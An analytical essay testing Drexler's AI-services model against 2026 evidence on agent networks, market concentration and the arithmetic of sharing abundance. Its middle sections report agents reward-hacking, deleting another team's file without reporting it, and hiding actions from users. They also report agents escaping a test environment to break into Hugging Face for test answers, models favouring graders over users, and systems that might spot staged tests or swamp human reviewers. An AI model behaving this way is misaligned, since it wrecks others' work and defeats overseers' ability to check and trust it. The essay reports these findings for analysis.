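Tomašev and colleagues treat Drexler's model as a precedent for their patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. One agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, so that together they can write a financial report that no single agent could. The researchers argue that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, which leaves room for cheap specialist agents and for software that routes work to them.

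Tomašev and colleagues are more worried by this prospect than Drexler is. A patchwork might cross the threshold without anyone noticing, since developers test models one at a time. A group of agents, like a corporation, can also have aims that differ from its members' aims. If the members are copies of one model, they will coordinate more easily. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage over human organisations, but it is a weakness for Drexler's scheme of mutual criticism.

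They propose putting the agents in a market with controlled connections to the outside world. An agent would deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it for malicious or negligent conduct, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity surged. They note that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so buyers may prefer agents without them unless the market rewards certified safety. They still think many interacting agents could be easier to govern than a single opaque AI, because overseers can record and regulate the agents' interactions.

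The hypothesis depends on individual models having large gaps in their abilities. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could complete only those software tasks that take a person less than three hours. As of late 2026, single agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Networks of agents may still matter for cost and scale, but general ability is now less likely to require them.

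### Personal agents with no finishing point

Some of the newest products fit poorly into either of Drexler's categories. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts its user connects, and it doesn't need an instruction each time.

A Dot meets only half of Drexler's definition of a service, which requires limits on both resources and time. The user's accounts set some limit on its resources, though it can do a lot with a credit card and an email address. It has no time limit, because looking after someone's affairs is never finished. A Dot isn't a unified agent either, since it is supposed to pursue its user's goals and not its own. It is closer to a household steward who has the keys and a standing instruction to keep things in order.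 Much of the case for the safety of services relies on their jobs ending, which doesn't apply to the open-ended work that OpenAI sells a Dot to do for $20 a month.

### Cheating on bounded tasks

An agent can ignore clear limits on its task. One form of this is reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. Its 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

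OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also lists cheating rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

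*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop, and the researchers attributed the behaviour to training methods. When users challenged the models, fewer than half called the behaviour wrong. Outside evaluations, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide something.

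Drexler's 2026 synthesis classes reward hacking with the problems that engineering and governance can solve. The spread from 0.8% to 62.8% supports this view, since companies that build broadly similar systems would be unlikely to get such different results if cheating were inseparable from capability. But cheating also weakens his argument that a system with a bounded task has nothing to gain from extra resources. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The test was a bounded task, but what the agents needed to pass it was on another company's computers. Ngo and Shah had discussed this possibility in the abstract.

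### Why training on tasks may produce wider aims

An agent that cheats may still have no aim beyond its current task. Drexler's case depends on this being the norm. He argues that developers select models for task performance rather than survival, so models apply goals to tasks without becoming organised around those goals. Two studies from 2026 bear on whether training on bounded tasks keeps a model's aims bounded.

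In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. This run included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader would reward.

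Nobody had given the model the task of pleasing graders. However, a model that aims to translate well and one that aims for a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good translation, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone which one training has produced. When the grader and the user want different things, the model that aims for a high score will follow the grader in translation, programming and everything else.

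*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical account of why traits spread in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes, split evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds, a habit useful in only one of them gets 1,000 chances to grow stronger. With a thousand kinds, it gets ten. A habit useful in every kind gets 10,000 chances in both cases.

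Drexler's translation system was trained on one kind of task, so on this account it was among the least likely to acquire an aim that spanned tasks. The general models that have replaced such systems are trained on many kinds of tasks before anyone assigns them a role. This breadth makes them useful as components, and it may also give them shared traits that no single task required.

This still falls short of the unified agent that Drexler's critics fear, because a model can seek a high score on its current task without having any long-term plan. Højmark and colleagues also studied only one run of one model, and safety training might have changed the outcome. But InternetUA also mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. Drexler can still argue that developers can train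 models to have bounded aims, but he can no longer assume that bounded tasks alone will produce them.

### Whether people will keep the decisions

Drexler's account also assumes that leaders will keep strategic choices for themselves. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued about this in public. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge.

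Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is close to Drexler's own, and no chief executive in the dispute defended giving up control. That fits Drexler's expectation that people at the top want to stay there, but it is weak evidence, because an executive would face serious consequences for saying anything else. The reported views of the employees fit his argument less well, since some of the people who build these systems apparently do not think that humans should always have final authority.

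The dispute also concerned an open transfer of power, but people may lose control in a less visible way. A minister who approves 300 AI recommendations a day still formally makes every decision. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work by giving them more than they can examine. Even if no decision is urgent, there can be so many that people lack the time for thought that Drexler relied on.

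### What present systems cannot reveal

Drexler cites the widespread use of compound systems and task-focused workflows as evidence for his view. But unified agents may be rare because nobody has yet built one that works well over years, in which case their rarity is not evidence that people prefer services.

Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when the number of tasks is large. If an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without cheating, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At a million tasks a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 cases of cheating a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. The same rate of cheating can also do more harm as agents take on more important work.

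The harder problem is that a weak system and a safe one can behave alike. An agent that could not keep control of a stolen data centre has no reason to steal one, whatever its goals, so its restraint doesn't show what a much stronger agent with the same goals would do. Testers can stage an opportunity to seize resources, but a system that could exploit a real opportunity might also be able to recognise a staged one and leave it alone.

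## Market evidence on whether AI provision concentrates

Drexler recognised that a world of bounded services could still have a single owner. In section 34 of his 2019 report, he describes three things as "only loosely coupled": which organisations do AI research, how closely their tools fit together, and how they divide the work into tasks.

He thought automation would probably favour large companies with integrated systems, but he saw strategic uses for both concentrated and dispersed capabilities. Concentrated capabilities are easier to control centrally, while dispersed capabilities give organisations more reason to be open with one another, because each holds part of what the others need. Whether services continue to come from many providers depends largely on economics.

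### Why size pays

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives economic reasons to expect AI provision to concentrate. A developer pays a very large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and little for each answer it produces. Computing for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years.

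Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion training equally good leading models, and serving each user costs another $20 a year. To break even in the first year, the one with a billion users must charge each of them $30, including $10 for training, while the one with ten million users must charge $1,020, including $1,000 for training. The larger company can also sell the same model to programmers, travel agents and hospitals, which gives it more ways to reach a billion users.

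The number of companies that can survive depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of staying in it. If customers pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each competitor must spend $10 billion a year on training, the market can support at most ten companies. If training costs then triple every year while this surplus only doubles, after three years each competitor must spend $270 billion out of a total surplus of $800 billion, which leaves room for two.

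Providers with many users can learn from their requests and corrections, but Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that laggards can even benefit if extra data loses its value quickly enough. A model may learn very little from its ten-billionth conversation. Network effects are also weaker than on social media, since a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when a friend joins. Chips, electricity and skilled researchers are harder for a newcomer to get. Researchers want to work where computing power is plentiful, so a company that has secured chips can recruit more easily.

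Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop". A company whose internal model writes better code than its rivals' models will finish its next model sooner, and its lead can grow with each round unless further progress becomes much harder. This is Drexler's recursive improvement with all the tools inside one firm. The loop could produce a monopoly even if customers could switch freely, because the leader's advantage comes from using its model internally rather than from selling it.

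### Why rivals may keep up

The economist Robin Hanson took the opposite view in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a response to Drexler's report. Hanson notes that, unlike Marx and Engels, most scholars today don't think a few giant firms would take over the capitalist economy if firms were left unregulated. Economists study how large firms grow by looking at whether they make what they need or buy it. An airline can buy its meals from a caterer because a contract for meals is easy to write, but it will probably plan its own routes because so many of its other decisions depend on them. Hanson argues that smaller firms tend to be more efficient where such close coordination isn't needed.

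Drexler's services are more like the meals. A bounded task with a clear result is easy to put in a contract, so separate firms can supply it. Hanson traces the idea to a 1988 proposal by Drexler and Mark Miller for computer systems made of small modules, each with its own resources and property rights.

Hanson's argument is more convincing for the use of AI models than for their training. A law firm can buy translation from one supplier and document search from another, but a training run can't be split efficiently between suppliers. His historical evidence also comes from firms run by people. Such firms stop growing partly because head office cannot keep track of what every branch knows, and an AI system that reads every branch's records might ease that limit. Hanson himself listed other forces that make technology firms larger than they need to be, including taxes that apply to trade between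 firms but not within them, and the fixed cost of complying with regulations.

Followers can also avoid much of the leader's training cost. They can adopt methods the leader has shown to work, hire its staff, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the company with ten million users could make a nearly equal model for $500 million, it would need $50 from each user instead of $1,000. Some customers would pay the extra $40 for better service or a supplier in their own country. But distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best model to itself.

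Some developers give away open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's permission. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. Korinek and Vipra describe such releases as competition pushing the price of a model to zero.

A lead in AI can disappear quickly. When they circulated the first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that the market was open to anyone with enough money. Others gave up, including Inflection AI. Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in 2024 as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

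Customers can keep the market open by using several suppliers. Korinek and Vipra observe that flat subscription fees discourage this, since few people want to pay twice for similar products, and they suggest common technical standards to make switching easier for businesses. Specialist firms with their own data also add choice, but less than their number suggests, because several can depend on the same supplier. For example, five competing medical tools might all run on one company's general model.

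Governments also spend money to depend less on foreign chip suppliers. The United States allocated more than $50 billion to its chip industry in 2022, and the European Union followed with €43 billion in 2023. By late 2024, China's latest state-backed chip fund was worth $47.5 billion.

### Revenue and prices in 2026

According to Korinek and Vipra, 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 went to products built on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI and Microsoft sold separately. By the end of October 2026, OpenAI no longer had the largest revenue. Anthropic reported a run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of about $81 billion in a filing with American regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at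 $50 billion in early October.

Anthropic therefore had about 62% of the two companies' combined revenue, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, since the figures are from different dates and the companies may count revenue differently. It also omits Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, so it does not show any company's share of the whole market. But a change this large in ten months suggests that the early leader had not already locked in its customers.

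The market has also grown fast enough to support more than one large developer. You and Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI's most important number* that the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That is faster than the historical tripling of training costs, although revenue is not profit. Growth may not continue at this pace, and Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

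Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 11 times its annual run rate and about six times the three government chip programmes combined. A newcomer would have to raise similar sums or find a much cheaper way to compete. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion and describes the frontier as a race between the two.

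Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply. OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text with GPT-4 by 92% in less than 20 months. On its page *Open-weight models*, the research institute Epoch AI describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. These cuts help customers, but they do not rule out a monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms competed at a loss for years before a few survivors began to collect monopoly profits. The market leaders' prices might also stop falling if demand outgrows capacity. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

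### Who has the computing power

Revenue is a poor guide to usage, because most people who use AI every day pay nothing, and an open-weight model running on a hospital's own machines may earn its developer nothing. Computing power is a better guide to how much AI work each party could do, and by that measure the largest AI developers are less dominant than their revenue suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, though OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

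Ownership of computing power is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest operators of data centres, owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computers. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Google also competes with Anthropic and has invested in it. Korinek and Vipra warned about this kind of arrangement. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing its own models, and they thought it could use its position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI now has other suppliers, which makes that harder, but a developer that owns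 few computers is still less independent than its revenue suggests.

The chips themselves come from even fewer companies. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. That figure excludes Google's own AI chips, which are not graphics processors. They provide about three-quarters of Google's computing power, or nearly a fifth of the world total, on Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia also depends on a few customers. Epoch notes that four or five of them provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Other steps in making chips have near-monopolists too, so a company that designs a new chip still depends on them.

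### How far behind the followers are

If followers stay close to the leader, a customer who loses access to the best model can switch to one that is nearly as good. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's broad index of ability. The gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than the three months Epoch measured in October 2025. Epoch found longer lags in particular fields, including six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture.

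These lags depend on how researchers measure them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures how much earlier a closed model first reached each leading open model's score. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index the paper uses, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not measure how long an open model would need to reach that score.

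The leading open-weight models are also becoming too large for most people to run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Smaller models can still make AI capabilities widely available. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

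A four-month lag leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a follower four months behind has 79% of the leader's ability, but only 25% if it doubles every two months. So even if the lag in months held steady, the gap in ability would widen if AI research sped up sharply, which is the case in which Drexler feared a wide gap.

Published lags also leave out unreleased models. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Parekh writes that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own unreleased models can do. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, a competitor that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. The delay matters most for the intelligence feedback loop, because developers can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

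Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leaders to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most intelligent tools. This would narrow the gap but also spread dangerous abilities sooner. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

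### Companies, countries and chokepoints

The market looks much less concentrated by company than by country. Several companies sell strong models, and a different company took the lead in revenue within a year. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models behind by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14. The five largest owners of computing power are all American. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

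China is thus much closer to the United States in model quality than in the number of copies it can run. The five American companies own roughly 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies together. With equally good models, they could run about 14 times as many AI systems at once to do research or hacking. The gap in usable computing power may be smaller, since Chinese companies can rent computers abroad and Epoch's data do not include every chip.

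Concentration by country matters more than concentration by company for a distributed outcome. A government can order all the companies in its territory to stop serving a foreign customer, share their models with the army or merge their research. Ten competing American companies would keep prices down and make it harder for any one chief executive to seize power, but they would not be ten independent powers if the American government took control of them. A country with only one strong AI company could still be an independent power if it controlled that company, the computers and enough electricity.

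Chokepoints can turn a commercial advantage into a political one. A near-monopoly in chips does not give Nvidia the power to govern, since it has no army and needs its customers. But the government with authority over such a company can deny chips to rival countries, although doing so also encourages them to build replacements. A chokepoint weakens Drexler's argument most when a single government controls it and no other country can replace the supply before the leader's advantage becomes decisive.

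On the late-2026 figures, no company is close to controlling AI provision on its own, and the United States is well ahead of China, though China could still catch up. That is enough for rivalry, because each country can make it harder for the other to dominate, but it protects everyone else much less. A country of 40 million people whose hospitals, banks and tax office all run on American AI can use competition between American suppliers to get a lower price, but that will not help if Washington orders the suppliers to cut it off.

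Korinek and Vipra propose requiring providers of general models to serve similar customers on equal terms, as electricity companies often must. Customers in other countries could rely on such a rule only as long as the provider's own government chose to enforce it. Open-weight models offer a firmer guarantee, because no supplier can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. A country with its own data centre could keep its hospitals and tax office running on a model some months behind the frontier. It would probably have much more trouble defending its networks against an attacker with the newest models and far more computers.

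## The arithmetic of shares under great abundance

If no country can simply take control of AI, the leading powers have to choose between sharing the wealth it produces and fighting for nearly all of it. Drexler argues that sharing looks better the more wealth there is. He supports this with a small model, presented in his 2018 talk on goal alignment and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He drew the model as a series of diagrams, but working through it with numbers makes it easier to see how much of his conclusion depends on abundance and how much on other assumptions.

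### Two powers and a growing total

Two powers, A and B, each hold half of a total of 1. The total then grows to either 1.5 or 1,000. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for typical world growth, it would take about 12 years to reach 1.5 and about 200 years to reach 1,000. He asks what happens if decision-makers expect the thousandfold growth within their planning horizon. The likelihood of such growth is a question for growth models.

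If A and B split the total equally, each gets 0.75 when the total is 1.5 and 500 when it is 1,000. If A takes 90%, B gets 0.15 when the total is 1.5, which is less than a third of the 0.5 it started with. When the total is 1,000, B gets 100, which is 200 times what it started with. A 10% share leaves B better off than it started whenever the total grows more than fivefold.

Drexler pointed out in the talk that abundance also changes which kind of greed is worse. If A takes all the growth, B keeps its original 0.5. When the total is 1.5, that is a third, much more than the 10% B would get if A took 90% of the total. When the total is 1,000, it is only 0.05%, and B would get 200 times as much if A took 90%.

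None of this depends on how much a power values extra wealth, but the claim that A has little reason to take 90% does. Drexler assumes "for illustrative purposes" that utility is the logarithm of a power's holdings, so that moving from x to y adds ln(y/x). Equal sharing then adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to each power's utility after the smaller expansion and ln 1,000 = 6.908 after the larger one. Raising its share from 50% to 90% would add a further

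ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588

for A. The size of the total cancels out, so this figure is the same in both cases. It amounts to 145% of the gain from sharing when the total is 1.5, and 8.5% when the total is 1,000. Drexler is right that the extra gain becomes small relative to the whole, but A still has exactly as much to gain from grabbing 90% as it had before.

### What a failed bid would cost

A bid for 90% is worth making if its chance of success exceeds

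p = [u(share) − u(failure)] / [u(success) − u(failure)],

where u is the utility of each result. Suppose that a failed bid leaves A with 10% of the total and B with the rest. The break-even chance is then ln 5/ln 9, or about 0.73, at both scales. Abundance makes no difference, because it multiplies the prize, the agreed share and the loser's portion by the same amount.

Now suppose that a failed bid destroys the growth and leaves A with its initial 0.5. The break-even chance of success is 0.41 when the total would have been 1.5, and 0.92 when it would have been 1,000. Drexler's argument works well here because the fight puts all the new wealth at risk. A war that wrecked the chip factories might do that, but a quick seizure of a rival's data centres might leave the growth intact, in which case the attacker would be risking only its share.

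Abundance adds less to the case for caution if war would be ruinous anyway. Two nuclear powers, for example, have strong reasons for caution even without AI-driven abundance. If a failed bid leaves A with 0.05, a tenth of what it holds today, the break-even chance is already 0.82 with the smaller expansion and rises only to 0.94 with the larger.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies similar arithmetic to the United States and China. In its example, each country holds 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one ends up with 10,000 and the other with 1, while a deal gives each 5,000. If utility is logarithmic and each country is equally likely to win, having no deal is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer the deal. Each would accept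 an even split unless its chance of winning was above about 92%.

That figure is high because the loser keeps one ten-thousandth of the total. The threshold would be the same if the total stayed at 20 units and the loser kept the same fraction. The deal also becomes unequal when one side is more likely to win. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would demand at least 91% of the resources, while China would accept as little as about 0.01% rather than gamble. Such a deal would avoid a fight, but China might not have enough left to remain an independent power.

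### Drexler's footnote

In a footnote to the essay, Drexler acknowledges that logarithmic utility does not quite fit his argument. He compares raising someone's income from $100,000 to $200,000 a year with a choice between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives both doublings the same value, but he thinks most people would be far more motivated to double the $100,000. He concludes that "context-independent utility functions" have limits, and that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which the decision-maker views it.

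This is a concession that the 0.588 does not shrink under the utility function in his own diagrams, so it has to shrink in the decision-maker's mind instead. Someone with 0.5 who looks ahead to 500 or 900 sees two enormous fortunes and may hardly care about the difference.

That is believable, but it depends on Drexler's assumption that growth comes in one large step. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings. If the powers renegotiate at every doubling, equal sharing adds 0.693 each time and a successful grab adds another 0.588, which is 85% of the gain from sharing, compared with 8.5% in the one-step case. If a failed grab loses only the latest doubling, the chance of success needed to break even drops to 0.54.

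The decision-maker's viewpoint will also change. Once A has 500, it may look at 900 much as the person on $100,000 looks at $200,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) similarly argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that people who bargain before they are rich may get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be ones that no amount satisfies. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the powers settling their shares early, while both fortunes still look enormous, and keeping to the settlement after they have grown used to being rich.

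### Steeper curves and straight lines

The value of extra wealth may fall faster than a logarithm implies. Economists often use a family of utility functions in which a single number, θ, measures aversion to risk. Utility is linear when θ is 0, so every unit of wealth adds the same utility, and logarithmic when θ is 1. Above 1, wealth cannot raise utility past a fixed ceiling. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use this family to ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. They prefer values above 1 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion lie there.

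When θ is 2, the gain from taking 90% instead of an equal share shrinks as the total grows. It is 0.593 units of utility when the total is 1.5, but only 0.0009 when the total is 1,000. The table gives the break-even chances for three values of θ.

| Utility | Failed bid leaves A 10% of the total, at either scale | Failed bid leaves A its initial 0.5; total would have been 1.5 | Failed bid leaves A its initial 0.5; total would have been 1,000 |
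|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (θ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Logarithmic (θ = 1) | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Steeper (θ = 2) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.9996 |

Even with θ at 2, abundance has no effect if the loser keeps a tenth of the total, because the loss shrinks in the same proportion as the prize. With linear utility, abundance raises the break-even chance of winning, but never above five-ninths, however large the total becomes. A power that values every unit equally would therefore gamble at slightly better than even odds.

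A steep curve also makes abundance less tempting. Suppose A could lose nine-tenths of its present holdings if B cheats on the agreement to share. With logarithmic utility, A would accept up to a 75% risk of this loss for a thousandfold gain. With θ at 2, it would accept only up to about 10%. The same caution that deters A from fighting could also deter it from any deal that exposed it to B.

Drexler's case is simplest for wants that people can satisfy completely. If A wants 5 units and has no use for more, then 10% of the larger total is already 20 times what it needs, and even a small risk makes a grab for more pointless. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) estimates that if world output grew 50 to 75 times, 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. If output grew a thousandfold, less than 0.5% of it would provide the same income. The paper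 concludes that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are.

### What wealth cannot satisfy

Some people want to be ahead of a rival, like the person Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic competitor has. A power that cares only about the ratio between its holdings and its rival's values equal shares of 1,000 no more than equal shares of 1. If a failed bid returned both powers to 0.5, such a power would lose nothing by trying, however poor its chances. Most powers presumably care about both rank and wealth. If A minds each doubling of B's wealth half as much as it welcomes a doubling of its own, the chance of success it needs to break even in the thousandfold case falls from 0.92 to 0.71.

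Drexler answers that growth can end poverty while leaving everyone's rank unchanged. This suits a power that wants to keep its place, but it can't satisfy two powers that both want to be first. He is less hopeful about the desire for power over other people, which he calls "problematic" and links to security. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that for most people this desire is limited too, since they would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. People who compete for high office may be more willing to take that chance.

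Territory can matter for reasons unrelated to what it produces. In his talk, Drexler expected that abundance would make fighting over resources in the South China Sea look absurd. That may be true of the fish and the gas, but a holy city does not become easier to divide when its claimants get rich. If holding the city is worth 1 unit of utility to A on the logarithmic scale, A would give it up in exchange for thousandfold growth, which is worth 6.9. But if both powers already have 500, B would have to raise A's wealth to about 1,360 to buy the city, and together they have only 1,000. Wealth is even less useful for settling such disputes when its marginal utility falls faster. With θ at 2, unlimited wealth would add just 0.002 to A's utility, so no payment would be enough.

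Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that as people grow richer, they will spend more of their money on whichever wants are slowest to satisfy. These wants might be altruistic, but they might also be for thousands of blissful copies of oneself or ever more shrines. The figures in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* give little reason to assume that wealth makes people generous. If billionaires earn a 5% return on their combined $16 trillion, they give away only about 6% of that income.

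Moral and ideological aims can grow with resources in the same way. A government that wants as many believers or flourishing people as possible may value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first. Its break-even chance is 0.56, the figure for linear utility, and it may regard an equal split as losing half of everything good.

### When different values help

Powers that want different things may have more to gain from sharing than powers that want the same thing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argued that agents with different values can each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. The philosophy paper *Moral Trade* gives an example in which Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria donates several hundred dollars a year to anti-poverty charities. Each thinks the trade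 has made the world better for a small sacrifice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to galaxies. One group wants a pleasant, fairly conventional society and could build it in the Milky Way, while another wants as much welfare as possible and could have all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want. In Drexler's model, suppose that 1% of the thousandfold total satisfies A completely, and that B's utility is linear in its resources. If A takes the 1% and B the other 99%, and failure would leave B with its initial 0.5, B would need about a 99% chance of success to risk the deal for A's 1%.

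Deals of this kind work badly when both sides have linear aims and want the same resources for incompatible purposes. For example, two groups that each want the whole universe to worship their own god can offer each other less than either could offer an environmentalist. Trade between two parties with linear aims can at most double what each achieves. Bargaining also gives each side a motive to threaten whatever the other cares about most.

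Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes another possible source of gains, a good that everybody values a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they could fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations that all of them would be glad to see. Each values a galaxy of self-simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so if they act separately they all choose the simulations. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one private galaxy and gets a million shared ones, which is a thousandfold gain by their own standards even though their utility is linear.

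The gain from sharing depends on the number of people. If only two powers owned everything, each would get two shared galaxies in exchange for one private galaxy, so the trade would be worthwhile only if each valued a shared galaxy at least half as much as a private one. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, perhaps among thousands, millions or even billions of people.

But everyone would like the others to contribute to the shared good while they keep their own simulations. Forethought looked for voluntary schemes that would prevent this and found none it trusted, so it prefers governments that can tax. A world of independent powers that nobody can compel might spread resources widely and still fail to fund anything shared. Forethought finds that a single dictator can even spend more on the shared good than a crowd that cannot coordinate, if private goods become less valuable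 as people get more of them, because one person runs out of private wants sooner.

### Who gets a country's share

The model treats each power as one person, but a country's share can go to very few people. If A's rulers kept 99.9% of its 500, the rest of the population would have 0.5, the same amount the whole country has today. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without support from the public or a wider elite, and so keep more of the national output for itself. A bargain that looked generous between countries could then leave most of their people no better off.

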